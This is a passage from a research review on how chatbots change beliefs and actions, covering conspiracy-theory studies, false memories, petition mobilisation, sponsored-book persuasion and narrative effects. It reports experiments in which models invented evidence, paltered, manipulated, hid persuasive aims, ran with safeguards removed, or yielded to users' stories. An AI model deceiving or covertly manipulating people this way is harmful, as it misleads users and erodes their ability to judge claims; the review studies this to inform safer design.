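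A second experiment, with 903 believers and a newer model, GPT-5.2, added a control group and tested a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. The person couldn't reply. Relative to the control group, the message had about 79 percent of the full conversation's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent). Most of the benefit of dialogue for this task therefore seems to come from knowing a person's reasons before writing.

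In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Neither this label nor whether GPT-4o wrote in a human-like tone significantly affected how much beliefs changed. In the expert group, 45 percent later described their partner in words that implied a human, while 21 percent suspected an AI, and belief change did not differ significantly between these two subgroups. Participants who named no conspiracy theory discussed another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Those beliefs fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories.

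Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. People's general attitude to AI still matters somewhat. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with 2.1 more points of belief change. But even people with rather low trust changed their beliefs by 10.7 points, so deference to a machine can't be the main cause.

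### Theories that are only days old

A model has much less to draw on when a conspiracy theory is a week old than when people have argued about it for decades, as with the Kennedy assassination. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether talking with a model could still reduce belief in such new theories. They ran one experiment with 472 participants in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views of the event. Some talked with a model about their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest chatted about something unrelated.

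Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. The reported differences imply that the list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point. Facts alone are evidently not enough, and they may have to address the reason a person gives for believing the theory. But the conversation also supplied more text than the list, and the model did more than recite facts. In the Trump conversations, it relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, asked more questions, and more often pointed out that an unanswered question isn't proof of a plot.

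It is uncertain whether talking someone out of one conspiracy theory makes them more sceptical of the next. Two months after the Trump experiment, police charged another man with trying to assassinate Trump. The odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second attempt were about half as high among participants who had talked with the model as among the others. The preregistered test after the Kirk experiment, about a later attack on a church in Michigan, showed no clear effect (a difference of 0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in general conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

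### Talking uncertain people into a theory

All of these models argued for the better-supported side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model argues for the other side. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 took part, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side.

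The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. The second used the ordinary version, and the third told that version to be accurate. The fourth compared models from four companies. An automated fact-check with web access rated the claims made in support of the theory, and the last column of the table gives the share rated false.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
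|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5 percent |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8 percent |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6 percent |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1 percent |

Without an instruction to be accurate, both versions of GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations, as often as the version without them. Among the other models, the estimated effect of promoting a theory was larger for Claude and Grok, and the estimated effect of arguing against one was larger for Gemini.

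The experiments had no control group, because earlier work had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. In the first experiment, the two groups ended about 26 points further apart than they began, and random assignment makes that gap trustworthy even without a control group. It is less certain how much of the gap came from the model raising belief in one group and how much from lowering it in the other. If belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the model would have raised it by 11.6 points and lowered it by 14.1.

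The model did seem more likely to produce very large changes when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, and 7 percent when it argued in favor. But the scale's upper limit accounts for at least some of this difference. Participants started at 55 on average, and anyone above 60 could not rise by 40 points. Someone at 55 would have to become almost certain of the theory to rise that far, but could fall as far without becoming as certain that it was false.

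### Trust in the misleading model, and how well corrections worked

In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose model promoted a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 among those whose model argued against one. The first group also rated its model's arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and reported learning more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10). One reason may be that the model agreed with a suspicion they already partly held. The results with ordinary GPT-4o were similar, though the difference in trust could have been due to chance. However, in the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, the debunking model received better ratings, which is hard to reconcile with these results and with the paper's own discussion.

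Before participants left, the researchers told everyone whose model had promoted a theory that it might have used false information. These participants then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where it had started, which shows that beliefs a chatbot has just created can be reversed. But few people outside an experiment will get a correction that comes within minutes, includes an admission that the model misled them, and covers exactly what they read. The researchers did not measure belief again later, so it is unknown whether the correction lasts, or whether it would work as well if it came a month later.

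### Telling the model to be accurate

The accuracy instruction, added to the system prompt, required the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. With this instruction, the effect of promoting a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of arguing against one hardly changed.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8 percent of conversations, the model didn't promote the theory at all and often ended up arguing against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64 percent of the usual effect. Of the 7.3 points that the instruction took away, roughly 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory.

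The evidence for this remedy is weaker than for the persuasive effects themselves. The researchers compared separately recruited samples and had not preregistered the comparison. Participants in the accuracy experiment were about 11 years younger on average, but age showed no reliable link with how easily people changed their minds, so it is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The remedy also depends on the operator wanting accuracy. Someone running a disinformation campaign would leave the instruction out, and preventing harm would then depend on the model's own training.

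GPT-5.2 shows that training can make a model less likely to promote conspiracy theories. When assigned to argue for a theory, with the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, it argued for it in only 21.4 percent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent and declined in another 15.6 percent. Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theory in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. People assigned to hear GPT-5.2 argue for their theory believed it 14.0 points less afterwards, and only 3.6 percent of the model's claims were false.

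### What people would post

Talking people into a conspiracy theory changed what they believed more than what they were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

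Conversations meant to promote a conspiracy theory had much less effect on what people would post. The share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by 4.1 with Gemini. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8. The three models that complied had moved belief about equally far in both directions, so belief can't explain the gap. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, since a false post can damage their reputation. That would slow the spread of a theory from person to person, although it wouldn't help the person who now believes it. The posts were never published, and people may be less careful on a real platform, where friends who believe the theory might applaud them.

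### False memories

A misleading chatbot can also change what people think they have read. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию*, a Russian-language news report, describes an experiment with 180 people. Each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain and then did a short unrelated task. The researchers divided them into five groups of 36. One group got nothing further, two groups read an AI summary of the article, and two groups discussed it with a chatbot. In each pair, one group got accurate information and the other got a mix of true and false details.

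Participants then answered 15 questions about the article's content, five of which concerned false details. Those who had talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. They were also less confident in their correct answers than people who had received accurate information. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the accurate versions or no AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

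Discussing the false details may have fixed them in memory better than reading them did. With 36 people per group, the experiment was too small to establish how much worse a chatbot is than a summary. Some participants may also have known that a detail came from the chatbot and assumed that the article included it. This would be misplaced trust rather than a false memory in the strict sense, but the result is similar if they later repeat the detail as something they read in the news.

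### What readers can detect

Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form for their experiments that information in the study might not be accurate, but participants still changed their minds. They rated the promoting and debunking models as about equally unbiased, although one made false claims at least twice as often as the other. The researchers didn't ask participants to pick out the false claims, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of what they noticed. A typical conversation lasted five minutes and contained about 12 specific claims about the theory. Hardly anyone could check them in that time, and readers who can't check a claim have little to judge it by except how specific and confident it sounds.

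Experience with AI seems to make people slightly harder to persuade. Frequent users changed their beliefs less in either direction, while people who trusted AI changed theirs more. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people also became warier of Claude after it had argued for an answer they were sure was wrong. But people can only learn wariness this way if they already know some of the answers, and those who are unsure about a theory mostly don't.

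Checking individual claims would not solve the problem either. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, ordinary GPT-4o still raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points. A model can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s, add truthfully that some documents remain secret, and leave the reader to infer a plot that never happened. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

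A model's persuasiveness and truthfulness are therefore separate, and developers have to test for both. GPT-5.2 was highly persuasive against conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* and mostly refused to argue for them here. Claude Opus 4.6 argued well both for and against them. A developer who measured only how far opinions moved, or how much users liked and trusted the model, would have no reason to prefer the honest version. The experiments on political issues also found that pushing a model to persuade can make it less accurate, so developers have to make accuracy a separate goal.

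## From changed opinions to petitions, donations and purchases

Conversations that promoted conspiracy theories changed what people believed much more than what they would post. Opinions and actions can diverge in a similar way on any subject. Suppose a chatbot raises a woman's rating of a petition to protect old woodland from 40 to 60 out of 100. She now mildly supports the petition, but she may still not think signing it is worth a minute of her time and the organisers' emails afterwards. Her neighbour has rated the same cause at 90 for years but has never signed anything, because nobody has asked him to. A chatbot could get his signature without changing his opinion. Researchers who want to know what people will do therefore have to measure actions as well as ratings.

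### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports the largest test of this kind, made up of one experiment from September 2025 and another from March 2026. In total, 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom gave 17,950 responses. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight causes, each with a real petition run by an organisation such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament or the Woodland Trust. About 80 percent then chatted with a model that tried to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted about a neutral topic. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

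Afterwards, participants could open a signing page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click to sign. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in 2025 and by 19.7 points in 2026.

The 2026 experiment used newer models, prompts designed to produce action, and some different causes. The prompts can't explain the whole increase, because one prompt appeared in both experiments and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16.2.

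The researchers measured several other acts:

| Act | Cost to the participant | Effect of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Donating part of a study bonus (2025) | Up to the whole bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +£0.08 |
| Clicking up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3 pence per click (2025) | Some tedious effort | +2.3 clicks |
| Leaving charity money with the organisation instead of moving it to another charity (2025) | Nothing | +11.3 points |
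| Directing 25 pence of charity money to the organisation (2026) | Nothing | +6.1 points |

The average donation rose by 4.9 percent of the bonus. The extra clicks were worth about 7 pence, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

Some people who talked with the model may have signed the petition because the cause was fresh in their minds after seven minutes on it, whatever the model argued. Comparing them with the control group, who had hardly thought about the cause, doesn't rule this out. A group that discussed the cause with a neutral model would show how much of the effect came from persuasion.

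### Support and signatures across conditions

The researchers found little evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The 2025 experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, with three types of prompt for each of five models. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the 2026 experiment, it was 0.18, which chance could easily explain.

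A model or prompt that was good at raising support was not reliably good at collecting signatures. With 15 conditions, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. The correlations also describe conditions rather than individuals, so people who came to like a petition may well have been more likely to sign it.

Participants' reports of how much they learned show the same pattern. Opinions changed more in conditions where people reported learning more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. Even the small number of conditions was enough to reveal a strong relationship with opinion change, but a relationship with signing would be harder to detect because signing varied less between conditions. In 2026, the effect on support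 ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, more than a tenfold difference, while the effect on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points.

A prompt can change opinions more without producing more signatures. The clearest example is the information prompt, which leads the model to fit more claims into its messages. In 2025, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but both produced about the same number of signatures. In 2026, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign.

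Facts still increased signing by 16.2 points, which is a large effect, but they lost the advantage they have over other approaches in changing opinions. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written product recommendations, in two experiments with 529 people. Simply stating a verified fact about a product's sustainability left choices at chance. Describing the good consequences of choosing the product, or saying that other people choose it, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice.

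### Eight strategies for getting people to act

The strategies in the 2026 experiment came mostly from research on how to turn intentions into actions. The examples in the table are invented and concern a petition to protect old woodland.

| Strategy | What the model tries to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation intentions | Settle when, where and how the person will act | "When this chat closes, open the form and type your name first." |
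| Commitment escalation | Move from a small agreement to a pledge | "You agree that old trees matter. Would you put your name to that?" |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You sound like someone who stands up for the places you love." |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine not having acted | "How would you feel if they felled the wood and you hadn't signed?" |
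| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy or outrage | "Picture a 400-year-old oak cut down in an afternoon." |
| Information about the issue | Make a factual case for the cause | "Here is what surveys show about the loss of old woodland." |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's act achieves | "A few hundred signatures persuaded this council to change its plan." |
| Combined | Choose freely among all of these | Any of the above |

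The combined strategy did best, raising signing by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Information about the issue came last. The 7.5-point gap between the best and worst is probably real, but it is small compared with the effect each of the eight strategies had. For a campaign, getting people to talk to the chatbot at all may matter more than which strategy it uses. Hackenburg and colleagues used the impact version in their Save the Children contest, so its success there is compatible with the weak result for general facts here.

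Participants also rated how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to evoke, such as emotion or regret. Most strategies scored highest on the experience they were meant to evoke, so the models followed their instructions. The combined strategy scored high on nearly everything.

### The unconvinced and the already sympathetic

The researchers also split participants by whether they had supported the petition before the conversation. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it, and signing rose mainly among those who had, which may explain why the effects on opinions and signatures differed.

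The researchers relate this to a distinction in political science between persuasion, which wins people over, and mobilisation, which gets existing supporters to act. A sceptic who moves from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed considerably but still has little reason to sign a petition. A supporter at 6 may only need to be asked. Facts are useful for persuading the sceptic, but the supporter probably accepts them already.

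This was an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions rose little because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. If they are right, experiments that measure only opinions will miss much of what a chatbot can do for a political campaign, because it can mobilise supporters without changing their opinions much.

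### Petitions, investments and supplements in three countries

In a study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues measured actions as well as beliefs among 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants made choices about petitions, charities, investment funds and food supplements without knowing that these were all fictitious. The researchers told some models to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and gave others only a hidden goal. The comparison group read one-sided information cards.

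| Act | Model told to manipulate | Model with a hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing an anonymous petition | 40 percent | 39 percent | 34 percent |
| Donating part of a bonus to a campaign group | 15 percent | 15 percent | 12 percent |
| Investing a bonus of about a pound or dollar | 62 percent | 60 percent | 52 percent |
| Giving up part of a bonus for a supplement trial | 11 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

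The percentages come from the study's published counts. Only the differences for the petition and the investment were statistically significant. In the health experiments, the model told to manipulate changed the preference of 55 percent of people who had first preferred the other supplement, compared with 46 percent for the cards, but people were no more willing to pay for a trial.

Cost alone can't explain these results. Investing a bonus put money at risk and requesting free financial advice did not, yet only investing increased significantly. Someone who believes an investment will double their dollar has a selfish reason to make it, while a donation offers no such return.

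The petition result is hard to compare with the one from the British experiments. Each person saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so people the model persuaded saw a different petition from the one they would otherwise have seen. If only signatures on the model's side counted, as the definition of the measure suggests, some of the increase came from changed opinions rather than greater willingness to act on them.

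### Choosing a sponsored book

Shoppers need less persuading, because they already intend to choose something. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments, run in January and February, with a total of 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

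Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books, and if so which ones. The last column shows the average share of the books each person named that were correct, counting zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified sponsored books |
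|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 percent | 17.9 percent |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 percent | 35.1 percent |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7 percent | 9.5 percent |

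Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference, so the large effect came from telling the model to persuade. The labels may have helped a little. The 5.7-point reduction could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be about 12 points.

The models praised nearly every sponsored book, but their treatment of the other books best predicted what people chose. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the alternatives or described them only briefly and flatly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. It would fit with what *Just Ask for a Table* found, that a short request from the user greatly reduced how often models recommended sponsored products. A table has the same columns for every product, which makes it harder to neglect the alternatives. However, that study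 measured what the models recommended, not what people bought.

### Whether people would give up a dollar for the book

An effect of almost 39 points is much larger than the effects on political opinions, but people's choices among free books are easy to influence. Many of the titles were probably unfamiliar, and participants lost nothing by choosing badly. Salvi and colleagues therefore offered participants a dollar in place of their book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers conclude that the models had really convinced people, because otherwise they would have given up the sponsored books more readily.

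The same figures show that this conviction was weak. Most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue whose prices averaged $7.40, and in a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. The chatbots influenced which book people took but did not make them more willing to give up money for one.

A seller could still profit from persuasion. If people kept sponsored books about as often as other books, roughly 21 in 100 would have taken a sponsored book over the dollar after persuasion, compared with 8 in 100 after using the search page. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and repeated the offer, most people who had kept their book chose it again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them and hardly changed in the search group.

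*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched people's ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. After an assistant recommended a brand that a user had not recently looked at, the chance that the user searched for it within a week was 7.2 percent, compared with 2.9 percent in similar periods before the conversation. The chance of visiting a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8 to 1.8 percent. Searches for brands in the same category that the assistant had not named rose much less.

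The study was not a randomised experiment, so some users may have become interested in the brand for other reasons. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that analyses this kind of consumer behaviour. They did not disclose how many people they studied and could not see whether anyone bought anything.

### Trying to change behaviour on Reddit

Giving up a habit is harder than signing a form. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited people who had recently had an abusive comment removed to talk with a chatbot about how they behaved online. About 12 percent agreed to take part without payment, giving 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no conversation.

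The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Some told stories or cited the community's rules, and many users found them condescending. Later versions asked more general questions, such as what makes an online discussion productive. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12 to 34 percent, and the share with hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent. Some users thanked the chatbot and said they would try to behave better.

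The researchers then tracked participants' actual comments for four weeks. They found no significant effect on how toxic the comments were, how many were toxic or whether moderators removed more of them. Combining all the chatbots into one group did not change these results.

Foote and colleagues suggest that some people may have told the chatbot what they thought was expected of them, while others meant what they said but didn't follow through. Users who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to have hostile conversations. The people who reflected may therefore have had little bad behaviour to reduce, which would make any improvement hard to detect.

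Unpaid conversations could still change behaviour despite this result. The median conversation had only three messages from each side, and the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were much older than those in the petition and book experiments. But a rating taken straight after the more reflective conversations might well have suggested that they had worked.

The acts that chatbots influenced cost at most a few pounds, and participants could usually complete them on the same screen within minutes. Voting, getting vaccinated or changing one's diet takes more effort, and people do it days or months later, when much of the effect on their opinions may have faded. Turnout would be practical to study first because public records in the United States list who voted, though not for whom. Researchers could assign people to conversations weeks before an election and check the records afterwards.

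## Stories, characters and familiar plots in chatbot conversations

In the petition experiments, facts did well at changing opinions but comparatively badly at getting people to sign. Charities and campaigners have long relied on stories as well. An appeal usually describes one sick child before it mentions how many children are sick. Psychologists have a theory of why stories might persuade people who resist arguments, and researchers have started to test it on stories that language models write. A conversation with a chatbot can also become a story with the user as a character, as happened in several of the most serious reported cases of chatbot influence.

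### Getting lost in a story

The theory of transportation comes mainly from Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They described transportation as absorption in a story, with attention, mental images and feelings all focused on its events. An absorbed reader may not notice someone coming into the room, and may fail to think of real-world facts that contradict the story.

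People weighing an argument compare each point with what they already know. Green and Brock suggested that absorption in a story persuades partly by interrupting this comparison, since readers who are enjoying a story don't want to stop and object to it. Vivid events may also affect readers somewhat as personal experience would, and readers may give extra weight to the beliefs of a character they like.

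In the first of four experiments, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping centre. They then answered questions about beliefs the story implies but never states, such as whether psychiatric patients need supervision outside hospital. Finally, they rated 15 statements about how absorbed they had been in the story.

The more absorbed half of the readers gave higher estimates of how common such violence is (11.35 versus 10.26 on a combined index, p = 0.05) and liked the victim more. Their views on supervising patients were also closer to the story's, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. Half the students had read the story labelled as a newspaper report and half as magazine fiction, but the label made almost no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed.

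This experiment did not assign people to be absorbed, so people who already feared violence may have become more absorbed in the story. Green and Brock found evidence against this in a smaller study, where beliefs recorded weeks earlier did not predict absorption. In their fourth experiment, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs moved further from the story's.

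The evidence that absorbed readers argue less with a story is more indirect. Students asked to list their thoughts gave answers such as "Horrifying", which the researchers could not classify as agreement or disagreement. In a later experiment, however, highly absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story.

Identification, a related idea, means taking on a character's point of view while reading. *Does the Story Matter?* (2025) summarises a model in which absorption and identification together weaken resistance, so that people feel less pushed, argue back less, and are less inclined to avoid a message they disagree with. A man who would throw away a leaflet about vaccination, for example, might finish a novel whose heroine decides to get vaccinated.

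### How much stories persuade

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on radio dramas, television series and films, with 24,380 people in total. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved towards the story's message by 0.28 standard deviations in their attitudes, 0.32 in their beliefs and 0.21 in their behaviour. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, the attitude effect would be about 7 points, somewhat less than the effect of a typical persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Effects measured after a delay were about as large as immediate ones.

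Stories had much less of an advantage over other messages with the same content. In 14 such comparisons, they did slightly better on average, but the difference was not significant for any outcome. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of entertainment may be that people choose to watch it, so a soap opera can reach viewers who would never have picked up a leaflet.

The evidence on written stories is inconsistent. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.063. The effect was significant for stories in audio and video but not in print. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports larger correlations, 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. By the usual conversion, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a difference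 of about 0.39 standard deviations, and 0.063 to about 0.13.

The weak result for print is uncertain evidence about text-only chatbots because it comes from comparing studies that used different stories as well as different media. In the experiment with 72 political clips, the words were the same in each format, and the format had little effect on attitudes.

### Stories that models write

In *Can AI tell good stories?*, an early test of model-written stories, Chu and Liu (2024) ran three preregistered experiments comparing stories by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, with human-written stories from earlier research and health campaigns. Readers were about as absorbed in ChatGPT's versions as in the human-written ones in two experiments, and less absorbed in the other. The persuasive effects were often similar.

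Readers also argued less with ChatGPT's stories in two of the three experiments, but they were never more absorbed in them, so something other than absorption must have reduced their objections. Chu and Liu think the model's fluent, logical writing makes its stories seem true to life, while its lack of lived experience limits how engaging they can be. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the comparison may understate what current models can do.

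People's beliefs about who wrote a story affect how they respond to it, separately from the text. Chu says in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* that readers dislike a story when they think AI wrote it, whether or not it did.

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) found a similar reaction to AI-written stories about civic questions. Between 33 and 48 percent of readers suspected that a model had written the text, but so did 28 percent of a control group whose text was not AI-generated. When the researchers revealed that AI had written the stories, several people were upset, especially those who had read about personal experiences, and some felt scammed. A reader who has sympathised with someone in a story may then doubt whether that person exists. The researchers note that participants may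 also have thought the citations in the stories were invented.

A model can also write a different story for each reader. *The As-If Machine* (2026) compared personalised stories about the risks of policies with a fixed vignette, a short description that was the same for everyone. The personalised stories changed attitudes by 0.16 more than the vignette in one study and by 0.54 more in another. The vignette in the first study was more moving, which could explain why the model's stories had less of an advantage there. The researchers checked how much of the gap between the studies this accounts for:

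predicted difference = extra emotional engagement × attitude change per unit of engagement = 1.024 × 0.073 ≈ 0.07

The actual gap was 0.38, so emotional engagement explains only about a fifth of it. The figure for attitude change per unit is a correlation, and people may report feeling more moved by a story because they agree with it. Either way, emotional engagement does not seem to be a good guide to how much a story persuades.

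A chatbot has no life of its own, but it can tell personal stories based on what users say about theirs, as the model did in the conversations analysed in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025). Participants found half of the messages that used such stories persuasive, the highest share for any strategy. However, asking about sources was the strategy most likely to come before an actual change of mind. The analysis covers only participants who changed their opinions, so it can't show how often stories fail.

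Stories also influenced the model, which changed its position in 40 percent of cases when participants described their own experiences. A user who tells a chatbot about her life may therefore be persuading it to agree with her, and may then mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

### Stories inside arguments and explanations

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a symbol called a delta. For *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) had student annotators label 620 posts and comments for whether they told a story and for features such as suspense. They trained classifiers on these labels and applied the classifiers to 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015.

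Comments that were one standard deviation more story-like had 57 percent higher odds of earning a delta, after adjusting for length and for differences between users. Only about 1.1 percent of comments earned one, so an increase of that size would raise the chance to about 1.8 percent. The link was much stronger for some story features than for others:

| Feature | Meaning | Change in the odds of a delta |
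|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Missing details about past events make the reader want to know more | +82 percent |
| Suspense | The text hints at what is coming and delays it | +16 percent |
| Event sequencing | Events follow one another in time | +6 percent |
| Agency | Clearly defined characters drive the action | +3 percent |
| Surprise | Unexpected information changes the reader's understanding | −11 percent |

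Nabhani and colleagues conclude that holding the reader's interest matters more than having characters and a plot. That fits transportation theory, but people, not models, wrote the forum comments they studied, and the researchers did not assign anyone to tell a story. Half the comments had fewer than 60 words, and many were probably questions or side remarks not meant to change the poster's mind. Comments that tell a story may simply be more serious attempts at persuasion. Two earlier analyses of the same forum, which used a different story detector, found weaker or negligible links between storytelling and persuasion.

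Much research on explaining AI predictions also uses the word "narrative", but only to mean connected prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

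People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation of a few sentences than when it gave none, even when its prediction was wrong. Explanations did not make people's judgements significantly more accurate. Those meant to be extremely persuasive increased reliance on the model less than the neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. None of the explanations had characters or a plot, so the experiment did not test the effect of storytelling.

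### Why facts beat stories on policy

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompting the model to tell stories changed people's opinions, but no more than simply telling it to persuade. Prompting it to provide information worked better than either.

The outcome measure probably explains part of this. Someone who rates a plan to raise the pension age has to consider its costs and how many people it affects, and a story about one exhausted roofer contains no information about either. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health communication, similarly links statistics, beliefs and attitudes to thinking, and stories and intentions to feeling. It advises campaigners to choose evidence that matches what they want to change. The petition results fit this advice, although those experiments tested emotional appeals rather than stories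 as such.

Chat may also be a poor format for stories. The students in Green and Brock's study read nine pages without interruption, whereas a chatbot user reads a few paragraphs and then has to reply. Each reply is an opportunity to object, and absorption is supposed to persuade by keeping people from objecting. The model has to invent its characters or borrow them, and a reader who knows or suspects this has less reason to treat the story as evidence.

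The policy experiments did not test much of what stories might be good for. Participants were paid to read, so any advantage stories have in attracting an audience could not show up. The experiments measured views on policies, whereas Rahmani and colleagues found that entertainment had its largest effects on prejudice against groups such as migrants and people with HIV. They also tested only stories told by a model, whereas Chen and colleagues found that a video with a teacher's true story did as well as a chatbot.

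### The chatbot as a character

All of these studies treat a story as something one party tells another. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, point out that a narrative can also be a way of thinking, such as the view that it is already too late to act on climate change. A person can adopt such a narrative without hearing it in full. The user and the chatbot can each write half of it, a piece at a time, over a long conversation.

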